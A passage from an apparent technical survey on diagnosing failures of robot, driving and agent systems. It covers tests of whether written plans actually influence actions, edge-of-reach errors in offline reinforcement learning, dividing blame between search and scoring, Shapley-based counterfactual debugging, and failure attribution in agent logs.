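Suppose the delivery robot writes a sentence before it moves. On the morning it hits the barrier, it writes "The corridor is clear, so I will go straight on" and then drives forward. An investigator who trusts the sentence would conclude that the robot failed to recognize the barrier and start by improving its vision. But the network may compute the wheel speeds from the camera image without using the sentence. In that case, correcting every sentence the robot writes would not stop it from driving into barriers.

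A stated plan or forecast is *faithful* if it influences the action. To test this, an investigator changes the plan, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the action changes. In this case, the investigator loads the saved image, replaces the sentence with "The corridor is blocked, so I will turn back" and recomputes the wheel speeds. If the robot would still drive on, the original sentence probably wasn't the reason it drove in.

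### Plans that decide the action and plans that accompany it

A planner that has to carry out the highest-scoring plan from its search passes this test by design, provided the score depends on the forecast. If an engineer changes the forecast for the short corridor from arriving to stopping, that route's score falls and the planner takes the other route. A learned score may not depend on the forecast, so the recorded score can explain the planner's choice even when the forecast doesn't. Cosmos Policy's value head made almost no use of the information in its forecasts. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also had WAMs choose among several sampled actions by their imagined outcomes, and the scores it tested recovered little of the improvement that picking the best action would have brought.

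A network that outputs a plan along with an action gives no such guarantee. Let *o* be the observation, *z* the written plan and *a* the action. Most policies that write before acting have the form

p(*z*, *a* | *o*) = p(*z* | *o*) · p(*a* | *o*, *z*).

The last factor includes the observation as well as the plan, so the network can choose its action from the image and ignore the plan. If the plans in the training data always follow from the images, the network can fit the data without using the plan, just as a world model can fit demonstrations without using the action. The plan and the action would still usually agree because both came from the same image, so the problem may go unnoticed in training.

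### Replacing the text in self-driving models

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran the replacement test in the CARLA simulator on three driving models that write out their reasoning. They first measured how often a model's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down agreed with the speed it then chose. Agreement was highest for ORION, at 74 to 100 percent depending on the scene and the distance. It was often much lower for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. When that model was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane, its stated intention matched its chosen speed only 13 percent of the time.

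The researchers then replaced the text while keeping the images and random numbers the same. As a control, they ran each model's own text through the same procedure, which changed nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that the driving model ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. It shortened ORION's planned path at 82 percent of steps. The same words in random order did so at 81 percent, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the average effect. The text influenced ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. ORION's text and actions had agreed because both depended on the same images.

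Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened its planned path for the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the text about a car stayed in place for 5.9 seconds of driving, Alpamayo ended up 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Its agreement score was poor partly because it slowed down early and its stated plan was still to brake when it was already crawling.

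ORION shows that the test needs a stricter standard. A change in the action proves that the text had some influence, but the text can serve as an explanation only if the action changes in the direction the text describes.

Faithful text also creates a risk, because mistakes in it can change how the car drives. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and kept telling Alpamayo that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it always stopped when it used its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Mistakes in ORION's text are less likely to affect its driving, but its text also explains less about why it acted. The effects on Alpamayo may be smaller on real roads, because NVIDIA trained it on real recordings and the unfamiliar simulated images may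 have made it rely more on the text.

### Scrambling a robot's forecast

Comparing DreamZero's videos with the robot's actions could not show whether a bad video caused a bad action. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of influence by building two matched pairs of WAMs. In each pair, only one policy had access to the generated video when choosing its movements.

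They tested familiar conditions on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. For unfamiliar conditions, they trained on the LIBERO benchmark and tested on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the layout, viewpoint, lighting and other details.

Comparing separately trained policies can't show what a forecast does at the moment of acting, so Tang and colleagues also altered forecasts inside the two policies that could read them. Each forecast consists of two future time slots, stored as latent numbers. In one test, they mixed noise into both slots, at up to 50 percent strength. In the other, they reversed the order of the slots. Both tests left the current camera image unchanged.

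| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in success from access to the video, first pair | −2.33 points | +16.14 points |
| Change in success from access to the video, second pair | −4.00 points | +14.93 points |
| Strongest noise: change in actions | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent |
| Strongest noise: change in success | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Reversed order: change in actions | 2.30 to 2.41 percent | 12.79 to 14.36 percent |
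| Reversed order: loss of success | 6.08 to 11.08 points | 24.24 to 32.37 points |

The forecasts clearly influenced the actions, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the order of events in the forecast rather than its exact content. This is a problem for an investigator, who would normally look at the content, such as which object the gripper is reaching for.

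However, neither test replaced the forecast with a different plan. Noise degrades a forecast of the robot reaching for a red block, but it doesn't turn it into a forecast of the robot reaching for a blue one. The policy might still reach for the blue block if it were given a clear video of the robot doing so. A reversed forecast is also unlike anything in the policy's training data, so it could disrupt the policy without conveying any meaning, as the repeated word did with ORION. The closest equivalent of Nguyen and colleagues' test would be to insert a realistic video of a different action and see whether the robot performs that action.

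The two columns of the table also involve different robots and tasks, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference between them. A further check used recordings from real robots, without having a robot carry out the predicted actions, and its results are consistent with the gains in the right-hand column. On kinds of task left out of training, a design that uses generated video predicted 53.8 percent of action values to within 0.1, compared with 51.8 percent for one that doesn't.

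### Correct plans that the robot does not carry out

Robots that write their plans can fail in a simpler way, by writing the right plan and then doing something else. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted π0, a vision-language-action policy from Physical Intelligence, to write all the steps of a task, which steps it has finished and which comes next. It then acts until it is ready to update the plan. After training on ten household tasks, its plans for those tasks were always correct, but it completed the tasks only 92 percent of the time, so the failures came from its movements. In another example, the robot planned to pick up a can of soup but grasped the cream cheese.

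Wu and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, leaves the policy unchanged. For each step of the plan, it samples ten possible action sequences and simulates where each would lead. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the simulated result with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. These are the success rates after training on the researchers' largest dataset:

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
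|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89 percent | 97 percent |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38 percent | 53 percent |
| New camera viewpoint and background | 25 percent | 45 percent |

The policy could evidently produce movements that carried out its plan, but not reliably. SEAL can't help when none of the ten candidates works. On new combinations, a policy trained on the smallest dataset did no better with SEAL (16 percent) than without it (18 percent).

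SEAL also had the advantage of predicting outcomes with copies of the simulator the robot was acting in. A real robot would need a digital replica of its surroundings or a learned world model, and learned models often predict success for actions that fail. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object. Sampling and checking ten candidates took an average of 347 milliseconds per step, compared with 147 for one.

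Wu and colleagues define faithfulness as whether the action achieves what the plan describes, not whether the plan influenced the action. A robot that follows its plan to pick up the soup but knocks it over would fail their test, even though its plan is a reliable guide to what it was trying to do and the problem is its motor control. A robot that ignores its plan but picks up the soup anyway would pass, and its plan could mislead an investigator the next time something goes wrong.

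### Correcting the text without improving the robot

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting a policy's text improves its actions. They trained a separate model to detect when a policy's reasoning is about to go wrong and steer it towards more accurate words. On Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 76 to 90 percent. The collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent on 300 difficult scenes. It also fell from 16.2 to 15.3 percent across all 888 scenes, but that drop could be due to chance. The improvement on difficult scenes fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo responds to what its text means.

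The same method did not help DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a robot arm that writes a short text before every ten movements. Its statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69 to 90 percent correct, but its success rate stayed at about 78 percent over 1,509 attempts. Karnik and colleagues then replaced or removed the text. The robot succeeded in 86 of 100 attempts with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing the text did alter many of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text described.

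Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a much larger effect in the same policy. They gave it false instructions, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". The policy wrote its reasoning from the false instruction and achieved the original goal only 11.5 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the false instruction but inserted the reasoning the policy would have written for the true one, success rose to 59.3 percent. With the correct instruction and reasoning, it was 97.3 percent.

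Different test conditions may explain much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in the same scene, so after they changed the instruction, only the inserted reasoning still contained the right goal. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the policy could work out what to do from the image and a correct instruction. A policy may therefore rely on its text mainly when its other inputs leave the task unclear. An investigator should run the replacement test on the input from the failure itself, because a result from another situation may not apply.

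Training can strengthen the connection between the stated plan and the action, but not always enough. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the policy, argues that reasoning helps only if training rewards the reasoning and the action together for completing the task. Without that reward, the policy's success rate fell by 32.0 points when the effects of its actions were changed, about the same as the 31.6-point drop for a policy with no reasoning. Karnik and colleagues tested a version that had received this training and still found that its movements often didn't follow its text.

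### Checking each link from image to action

A written plan can go wrong at several points between the camera image and the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, split a driving model's reasoning into a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, followed by the path the car would take. Under their strictest standard of faithfulness, each stage depends only on the one before it, so the image can affect the path only through the text. Testing this requires changing the text at each stage, which they considered impractical during training.

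They used a weaker standard instead, checking whether the two stages in each of five pairs were consistent. They also trained a model called Pinocchio to spot inconsistencies, and used its scores as an extra reward when training the driving model. The table gives the percentage of consistent results on about 20,000 scenes from German roads, after training on American ones.

| Pair of stages | Imitation only | Rewarded for an accurate path | Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | Rewarded by Pinocchio |
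|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Description and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five pairs | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

When the model had been trained only by imitation, its manoeuvre followed from its justification 95 percent of the time, but its description matched the image less than half the time, and its path matched its justification less than half the time. Someone who read only the text could find it convincing and miss both mismatches. An engineer who checks each pair separately can see where the reasoning first departs from the scene or the action.

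Rewarding consistency during training improved it, but path error was about 4 percent larger than when training rewarded accuracy alone. Google's Gemini both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and judged the final results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce text that Gemini rates as consistent. However, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of checks. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that text can pass all five checks and still be a rationalization, if the network computes the path some other way.

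The researchers hoped that more consistent reasoning would help with rare dangers, so they edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognized the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6 percent of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to show that one model is better.

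### Dropping the forecast to save time

WAMs that skip the forecast at run time, like the one in *Fast-WAM*, do so for speed. Fast-WAM chooses its movements in 190 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time taken by policies that generate video first. On simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 and 91.3 percent for two versions that generate video when they act. Without video prediction in training, its success rate fell to 83.8 percent.

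Generating a forecast at run time did not help on those tasks. But the training data included 25,000 demonstrations in randomized scenes, so even the randomized tests were fairly familiar. The result is therefore consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that access to video helps mainly in unfamiliar conditions, and with Fast-WAM's weaker performance on unseen tasks in *iWAM*.

Leaving out the forecast also removes it from the record. An investigator could switch the video branch back on and generate a forecast from the saved image, which might reveal something about what the network has learned. But that forecast could not have influenced the action, because Fast-WAM's design prevents the part that chooses actions from reading future video, even in training. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) proposes a compromise in which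 the policy predicts a short series of latent numbers and uses them to guide its movements. This restores a prediction that can affect the action, but an investigator would have to decode it.

An investigator can also change what the policy observes instead of what it predicts. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied why such policies miss moving objects by shifting the target and measuring how far the planned grasp moved with it. For ImageWAM, another fast design, the grasp moved 89 percent as far as the target at the start of the task, but only 6 percent as far after 48 movements. Fast-WAM also became much less responsive. This locates the problem fairly well, since the policies could adjust to a new position at the start but kept heading for the old one later.

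### When the plan and the action disagree

A supporter of written plans could reply that even an unfaithful plan is useful, because a mismatch with the action is a clue. In one of Foutter and colleagues' edited scenes, a cyclist appears in the road. The model trained only for an accurate path generated text about needing to slow down, then a path that sped up. If the policy produced no text, an investigator would know only that the car accelerated towards a visible cyclist. The text shows that some part of the network had detected the danger, so the fault probably lies between recognizing the cyclist and choosing a speed.

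This is a real advantage, but mismatches also occur when nothing goes wrong. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, most of DeepThinkVLA's texts stated a plan to grasp or release something. The robot's fingers then moved in the stated direction 9.0 percent of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9 percent of the time and barely moved the rest of the time. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the hand may need to travel before it can grasp. The robot also completed 79 percent of its tasks, so an investigator who finds a mismatch in a failed attempt needs to check how often the same mismatch appears in successful ones.

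Alpamayo's text also disagreed with its actions when the car had already slowed down, even though the text strongly influenced its driving. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a plan is unfaithful, and ORION shows that agreement doesn't prove that it is faithful. If the delivery robot writes that the corridor is blocked and drives in anyway, the investigator still has to replace the sentence and recompute the wheel speeds. If the speeds stay the same whatever the sentence says, the engineers should look for the fault in how the network turns images into movements.

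## Whether blame can be divided among model, planner and training method

Replacing a robot's written plan shows whether the plan influenced the action. Investigators can test other parts of an agent in a similar way, and an agent with a world model has more parts to test. The model makes predictions, a score rates them, a search selects which actions to consider, and a training method shapes what the agent learns. Separate parts allow a more exact diagnosis, but they also make it easier to blame the wrong part, as researchers in offline reinforcement learning did for several years.

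### A wrong diagnosis in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't act in the real environment. One family of methods trains a world model on the recordings, then trains a policy on rollouts the model generates. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, because the model's errors build up. The basic procedure produced poor policies. Researchers attributed this to model exploitation, so they penalized policies for going where the model was uncertain, and the results improved.

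Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether model errors were the only problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. If so, the policies should have done at least as well as before, but most did much worse.

The table gives scores for three simulated robots on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance. The recordings came from a half-trained policy ("medium"), its training history ("mixed"), or half-trained and expert policies together ("medium-expert"). RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

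| Robot and recordings | Existing method, learned model | Existing method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
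| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The existing method is MOBILE, the best of the family at the time. Under the true dynamics, there is no uncertainty to penalize, so every method in the family that relies on uncertainty penalties becomes the same procedure and fails in the same way.

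### Values that training never corrects

The fault lay in the short rollouts. These methods learn a value function Q(*s*, *a*), which estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. Whenever an imagined step leads from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, training updates the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γQ(*s′*, π(*s′*))

The new estimate for *s* relies on the existing estimate for *s′*. Other imagined steps usually start from *s′* and correct any error in its estimate. But the policy can reach some states only on the last step of a rollout, so no step starts there. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states, and training uses their values without ever correcting them.

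Suppose the delivery robot's recordings end at a doorway, the robot moves at most one metre per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. The robot can reach the point three metres past the doorway only at the very end of a rollout. That point is really worth 10, but the untrained network happens to value it at 50. With a cost of 1 point per step and γ = 0.9, the error spreads backwards:

| Position | True value | Learned value |
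|---|---|---|
| 3 metres past the doorway | 10 | 50 (never corrected) |
| 2 metres past | 8.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 metre past | 6.2 | 38.6 |
| Doorway | 4.6 | 33.7 |

If turning back at the doorway is worth 20, the robot should turn back, but it will drive on towards the overrated point even though the model predicted every movement correctly. In practice the error can also reinforce itself, because a neural network that raises its estimates for nearby states may raise its estimate for the edge state too.

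Two further findings support this explanation. On a walking task, the learned values grew so large that only predicted rewards of around 100 million could have explained them, but the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task with true dynamics, the trained policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 percent of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

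An engineer doesn't normally know the correct values, so RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for *s′*:

Qₙ(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(*s′*, π(*s′*))

The networks roughly agree about states where imagined steps start, because they all learn from the same data there, so taking the lowest estimate changes little. But nothing makes them agree about edge-of-reach states. If five networks value the point past the doorway at 50, 31, 12, 8 and 4, the update uses 4, and the robot turns back.

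The older penalties had worked by accident. A model tends to be most uncertain far from its recordings, which is also where most edge-of-reach states lie, so penalizing uncertainty kept policies away from them. The success of the repair therefore didn't confirm the diagnosis. The misdiagnosis would have mattered more as models improved, because the penalties shrink as a model becomes more certain. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. On harder tasks, model errors and edge-of-reach states could both cause failures.

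### Swapping in a perfect part

Other investigators can use the same test by replacing one part of the agent with a perfect version, leaving the rest unchanged and seeing whether the failure persists. If it does, errors in that part can't be the whole explanation. If the failure disappears, that part contributed to it, but a weakness elsewhere may have too.

The swap should also change only one thing, which is hard to do. In the edge-of-reach test, using the perfect model set the uncertainty penalties to zero, so the swap removed a safeguard along with the model's errors. The collapse showed that something besides model error was wrong, but identifying it required the experiment with corrected values.

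Researchers often have no perfect model to swap in. Nobody has an exact model of a real corridor with people in it, for example, so most of these tests take place in simulators. Even there, the swap may not isolate the effect of the model's errors. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, gave a planner the true dynamics on two tasks but left out Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, because a problem with the simulator's physics would have confounded the result.

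A perfect search is usually impossible too, since nobody can try every sequence of actions. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a better search instead. It studies planners that turn camera images into latent states and score a plan by how close its predicted final state is to the latent state of a goal image. The planners search with the cross-entropy method, which samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats.

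The world models in the study mostly read actions in blocks of five. The standard search picks the five actions independently, so they largely cancel out. Yin and colleagues made the search pick one action and hold it for the whole block. Failures fell from 135 to 61 over 1,188 episodes, with the same models, scores and computing budget. A better search could therefore have avoided at least 55 percent of the original failures (38 percent at the lower confidence limit). A still better search might have avoided some of the other 61, so those failures cannot automatically be blamed on the model.

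### The same failures blamed on search and on scoring

Two groups, including Gao and colleagues, tested a world model called LeWM on Two-Room, where a dot must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. Both found that using the true dynamics did not help, but they blamed different parts of the system.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, success fell from 87.7 percent to 85.5 percent. In 86 of the 87 remaining failures, none of the action sequences in the logged search populations reached the goal. They concluded that the search was at fault.

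*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao et al., 2026) attributes the failures to the planner's score, the straight-line distance between latent states, which made some places far from the goal look close to it. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics lowered success from 92 to 84 percent for the nearest goals and from 24 to 19 percent for the farthest. Giving the search four times as many candidates under this score raised success by no more than 3.2 points on any of the four tasks. When the score was instead the distance along a chain of similar recorded states, the same search with true dynamics succeeded every time.

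The two sets of results are compatible because the cross-entropy method uses the score to decide where to sample next. A misleading score can steer the search away from every good plan, and the log will then contain none. Gao and colleagues' log shows what the search missed but not why. Their remedy, which reached 99.2 percent, doesn't identify the cause either, because it both starts the search from a similar demonstration and adds a second score.

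When two parts are faulty, their shares of the blame can depend on which one an engineer repairs first. You and colleagues' results for Push-T, with goals at a medium distance, show this:

| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 43 percent | 61 percent |
| True dynamics | 58 percent | 84 percent |

Repairing both parts adds 41 points. The perfect model adds 15 points if it comes first and 23 if it comes second, while the new score adds 18 if it comes first and 26 if it comes second. One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders, which gives the model 19 points and the score 22. These figures come from 100 pairs of starting points and goals, so the three-point difference could be due to chance.

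### Giving the planner a known solution

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) diagnose individual failures with a test that needs no perfect component. They have the planner score a plan that is known to succeed. If the planner rates it above every plan the search tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen this plan if the search had found it. Otherwise, the scoring was at fault. For the closed corridor, an engineer could enter the long route by hand and see how the planner rates it.

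The search caused 17 of 20 failures on a development set of Push-T tasks, but none on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On Metaworld, the score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues applied it to images of what really happened. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to guessing, so the predictions were the problem.

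These labels depend on the known solution and on the plans the search tried. A failure labelled as a scoring fault could also involve another good plan that the search missed. The labels also changed when the goal was twice as far away, and half of one model's Push-T failures became scoring faults.

Studies also define these failures differently. If a planner picks a bad plan because the model overrates it, Jia and colleagues count that as a scoring failure. Yin and colleagues count it as a search error if another search with the same model could have avoided the plan. Yin and colleagues' "model error" covers the score and the computing budget as well as the predictions. Percentages from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

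Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated prediction errors from scoring errors by carrying out the candidates from the last round of a small search. They measured how much worse the planner's top choice was than the best candidate, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means picking at random. In a maze, scoring the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones reduced this gap from 0.61 to 0.06. On Push-T, the gap fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so better predictions would barely have improved the final choice there.

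### Scoring a moment the robot never reaches

Some faults lie in how the parts fit together. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) studies planners that look *H* steps ahead but carry out only the first *K* steps before planning again. The planners score each plan by its predicted state at step *H*, which the robot never reaches under that plan.

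Suppose the delivery robot plans ten steps ahead, carries out two and replans, and the office is six steps away. A plan that waits for four steps and then drives gets the same score as one that leaves at once, because both reach the office by step ten. If the robot picks the waiting plan, it stands still for two steps, replans and may choose to wait again. It might never arrive, even though the model correctly predicted the result of every plan. An engineer who saw only the success rate could easily blame the model.

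Vesessook and Yang found that this kind of scoring can make a usable model look bad. Scoring the predicted state at the point where the robot replans fixed this on Push-T and Two-Room, and summing a cost over every step of the plan largely fixed it on a broader set of standard tasks.

Neither change was enough for a deceptive version of Two-Room with a distant door. The best single score reached 26.5 percent success, while a system that set intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to reach them achieved 78.8 to 92.7 percent. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well, so much of the improvement may not require a sophisticated planner.

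Planning too few steps ahead causes a different problem, which a perfect model also does not fix. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner looking only five steps ahead failed to reach distant goals even with exact simulator dynamics. Longer rollouts reduced the failures.

### Sharing the blame among the steps of a run

An investigator who has established that the model was wrong may still want to know which of its errors mattered. Li and colleagues developed *counterfactual debugging* for this. It starts with a policy that does well in a world model and worse in reality. The method replaces some of the steps in a recording of one real run with what the model would have produced, and measures how the return changes.

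Let *v*(*Z*) be the return gained by replacing the steps in a set *Z*. (Li and colleagues subtract the other way round, which only reverses the signs.) If the run has *T* steps, the credit for step *t* is its *Shapley value*, a way of dividing a joint result that comes from game theory:

φₜ = Σ |*Z*|! (*T* − |*Z*| − 1)! / *T*! × [*v*(*Z* ∪ {*t*}) − *v*(*Z*)]

The sum covers every set *Z* that does not contain *t*. The formula gives the average gain from replacing step *t*, over all possible orders of replacing the steps one by one. The credits add up to the gap between the model and reality. The earlier division of 41 points between model and score is the same calculation with two parts instead of *T* steps.

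Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts a trip of 40 seconds, for a return of 60. On the real trip, the lift comes 30 seconds late, and then the office door jams for 20 seconds. The trip takes 90 seconds, for a return of 10.

| Steps replaced with the model's version | Return | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Door | 30 | 20 |
| Lift | 60 | 50 |
| Lift and door | 60 | 50 |

Replacing only the lift closes the whole gap, even though the door also jammed. With a prompt lift, the robot reaches the door 30 seconds earlier than in the recording, and the recording doesn't show whether the door would have jammed then. Once a replay departs from the recorded states, the method uses the model for the remaining steps, and the model predicts a working door.

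If the lift comes first, it gets 50 points and the door gets none. If the door comes first, it gets 20 and the lift gets 30. On average, the lift gets 40 points and the door 10, although their actual delays were 30 and 20 seconds. The method can therefore credit an early step with differences that appeared later.

### Finding two blackouts among fifteen

A run of *T* steps has 2^*T* possible sets of steps, too many to test one by one. Li and colleagues therefore first treat each half of the run as a single step. They calculate the credit for each half, discard any part with almost none, split each remaining part in half and repeat. A run of 1,860 steps takes 11 rounds.

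The researchers tested the method on the Pong policy that scored 21 in the model and 15 in a version with 15 blackouts. The "model" was the ordinary game, so they knew exactly how the two versions differed. The method assigned all the blame to the blackouts at steps 536 and 1,311. The first of these led to a lost point only at step 600, so an investigator who looked just before the lost point would have missed it. Comparing images would not have singled out these two blackouts either, because every blackout made the screen equally wrong.

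In a similar run with 20 blackouts, the method needed 156 replays, and removing the blackouts it picked restored the full score. The same calculation without the halving failed even with 5,000 replays. In a simple grid world, the method found up to five planted errors in a run of a million steps.

The halving assumes that only a few steps matter and that they all push the return in the same direction. If one difference from the model lowered the robot's return by 20 points and another nearby raised it by 20, their block could get no credit and the method would discard both. The halving also assumes that the effects of steps in the same block roughly add up. Finally, the method needs a model that can start from any recorded state, and that state must include everything that affects what happens next.

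The method also explains only the gap between the model and reality. If a policy fails equally badly in both, there is no gap to explain, and the fault must lie in the policy, its reward or its training.

### Errors that learned models make by themselves

Li and colleagues planted the errors in those tests, but they also studied natural errors in two learned models, DIAMOND (which generates frames of Pong) and LeWM (which they used to predict how a robot arm would move a cube). Both models' predictions were too optimistic. DIAMOND overestimated the return by an average of 23.9 points after 2,000 steps, and LeWM predicted success in 21 of the 23 episodes where its planner failed.

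Nobody knows which natural errors are responsible, so the researchers tested the rankings by inserting real steps into the model's rollout, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model predicted the real result. The table shows the average number of insertions each ranking needed.

| How steps were ranked | DIAMOND, 14 runs of 100 steps | LeWM, 45 episodes of 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, in the direction of the gap | 2.7 | 7.0 |
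| Shapley value, by size alone | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Error in the predicted image | 6.0 | – |
| Error in the predicted latent state | 7.3 | 6.4 |

A Shapley ranking needed the fewest insertions on each model, but the best one differed between models. On LeWM, choosing the wrong one would have worked less well than looking for the largest prediction errors. Li and colleagues recommend trying both. Even the better ranking's advantage over image error on DIAMOND, and over latent error on LeWM, could be due to chance. The method's assumptions also fit LeWM poorly, because the interactions between blocks were about as large as the credits. Only 18 of its 45 failures needed fewer than five of the ten blocks.

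The largest prediction error can be the wrong place to look for the cause of a failure. In a reconstruction of a real drive, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 waited at a red light, moving 0.10 metres. In a world model called OmniDreams, the light faded and turned green, and the car drove 5.85 metres. Replacing one 0.8-second stretch near the start, before the light turned green, kept the car still. That stretch had one of the smallest image errors of the nine in the drive. Replacing the stretch with the largest error, about three seconds after the light changed, only reduced the distance to 4.79 metres.

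In another case, a simulated humanoid fell over while its world model predicted that it would stand up. The four stretches with the largest errors, up to 250 millimetres, accounted for only 3 percent of the gap. Two of the stretches identified using Shapley values had errors of about 15 millimetres. Li and colleagues chose both cases by hand, so the cases show that a small early error can decide the outcome, but not how often it does.

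## Diagnosing language-model agents from their written plans and traces

A language-model agent that books travel or repairs software usually leaves a detailed log. Each step contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the result (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). An investigator can read the reasoning without decoding a latent state, but the best automated methods find the step that caused a failure in only about half of short logs and two fifths of long ones.

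Suppose someone asks a team of agents to book a hotel room for the night of a conference. A planner assigns the work, a reader looks things up and a booker makes the reservation.

| Step | Agent | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | We need the date first | Gives the task to the reader | – |
| 2 | Reader | The event page should have the date | Opens the page | Workshop on 11 June, conference on 12 June |
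| 3 | Reader | The conference is on 11 June | Sends the date to the booker | – |
| 4 | Booker | The cheapest hotel will do | Tries to book it for 11 June | Error, sold out |
| 5 | Booker | The error may be temporary | Tries again | Error, sold out |
| 6 | Booker | The next hotel is also suitable | Books it for 11 June | Confirmed |

The team reports success, but the room is for the wrong night. The cause is at step 3, where the reader took the wrong date from the page, although the errors at steps 4 and 5 are more noticeable. Everything the booker did was reasonable given that date. Real logs are much harder to search. Huo and colleagues note that agents repairing software often take more than 40 steps, and that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

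### The earliest decisive error

Researchers call the task of finding the cause in such a log *failure attribution*. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it in terms of a rerun. Keep everything before step *t*, replace the action at step *t* with a better one that was available, and let the agents continue from there. If the task now succeeds, step *t* is a *decisive error*. The step to find is the earliest one:

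*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* turns the failure into a success }

In the hotel example, correcting the date at step 3 or having the booker check it at step 4 would fix the booking, but step 3 comes first.

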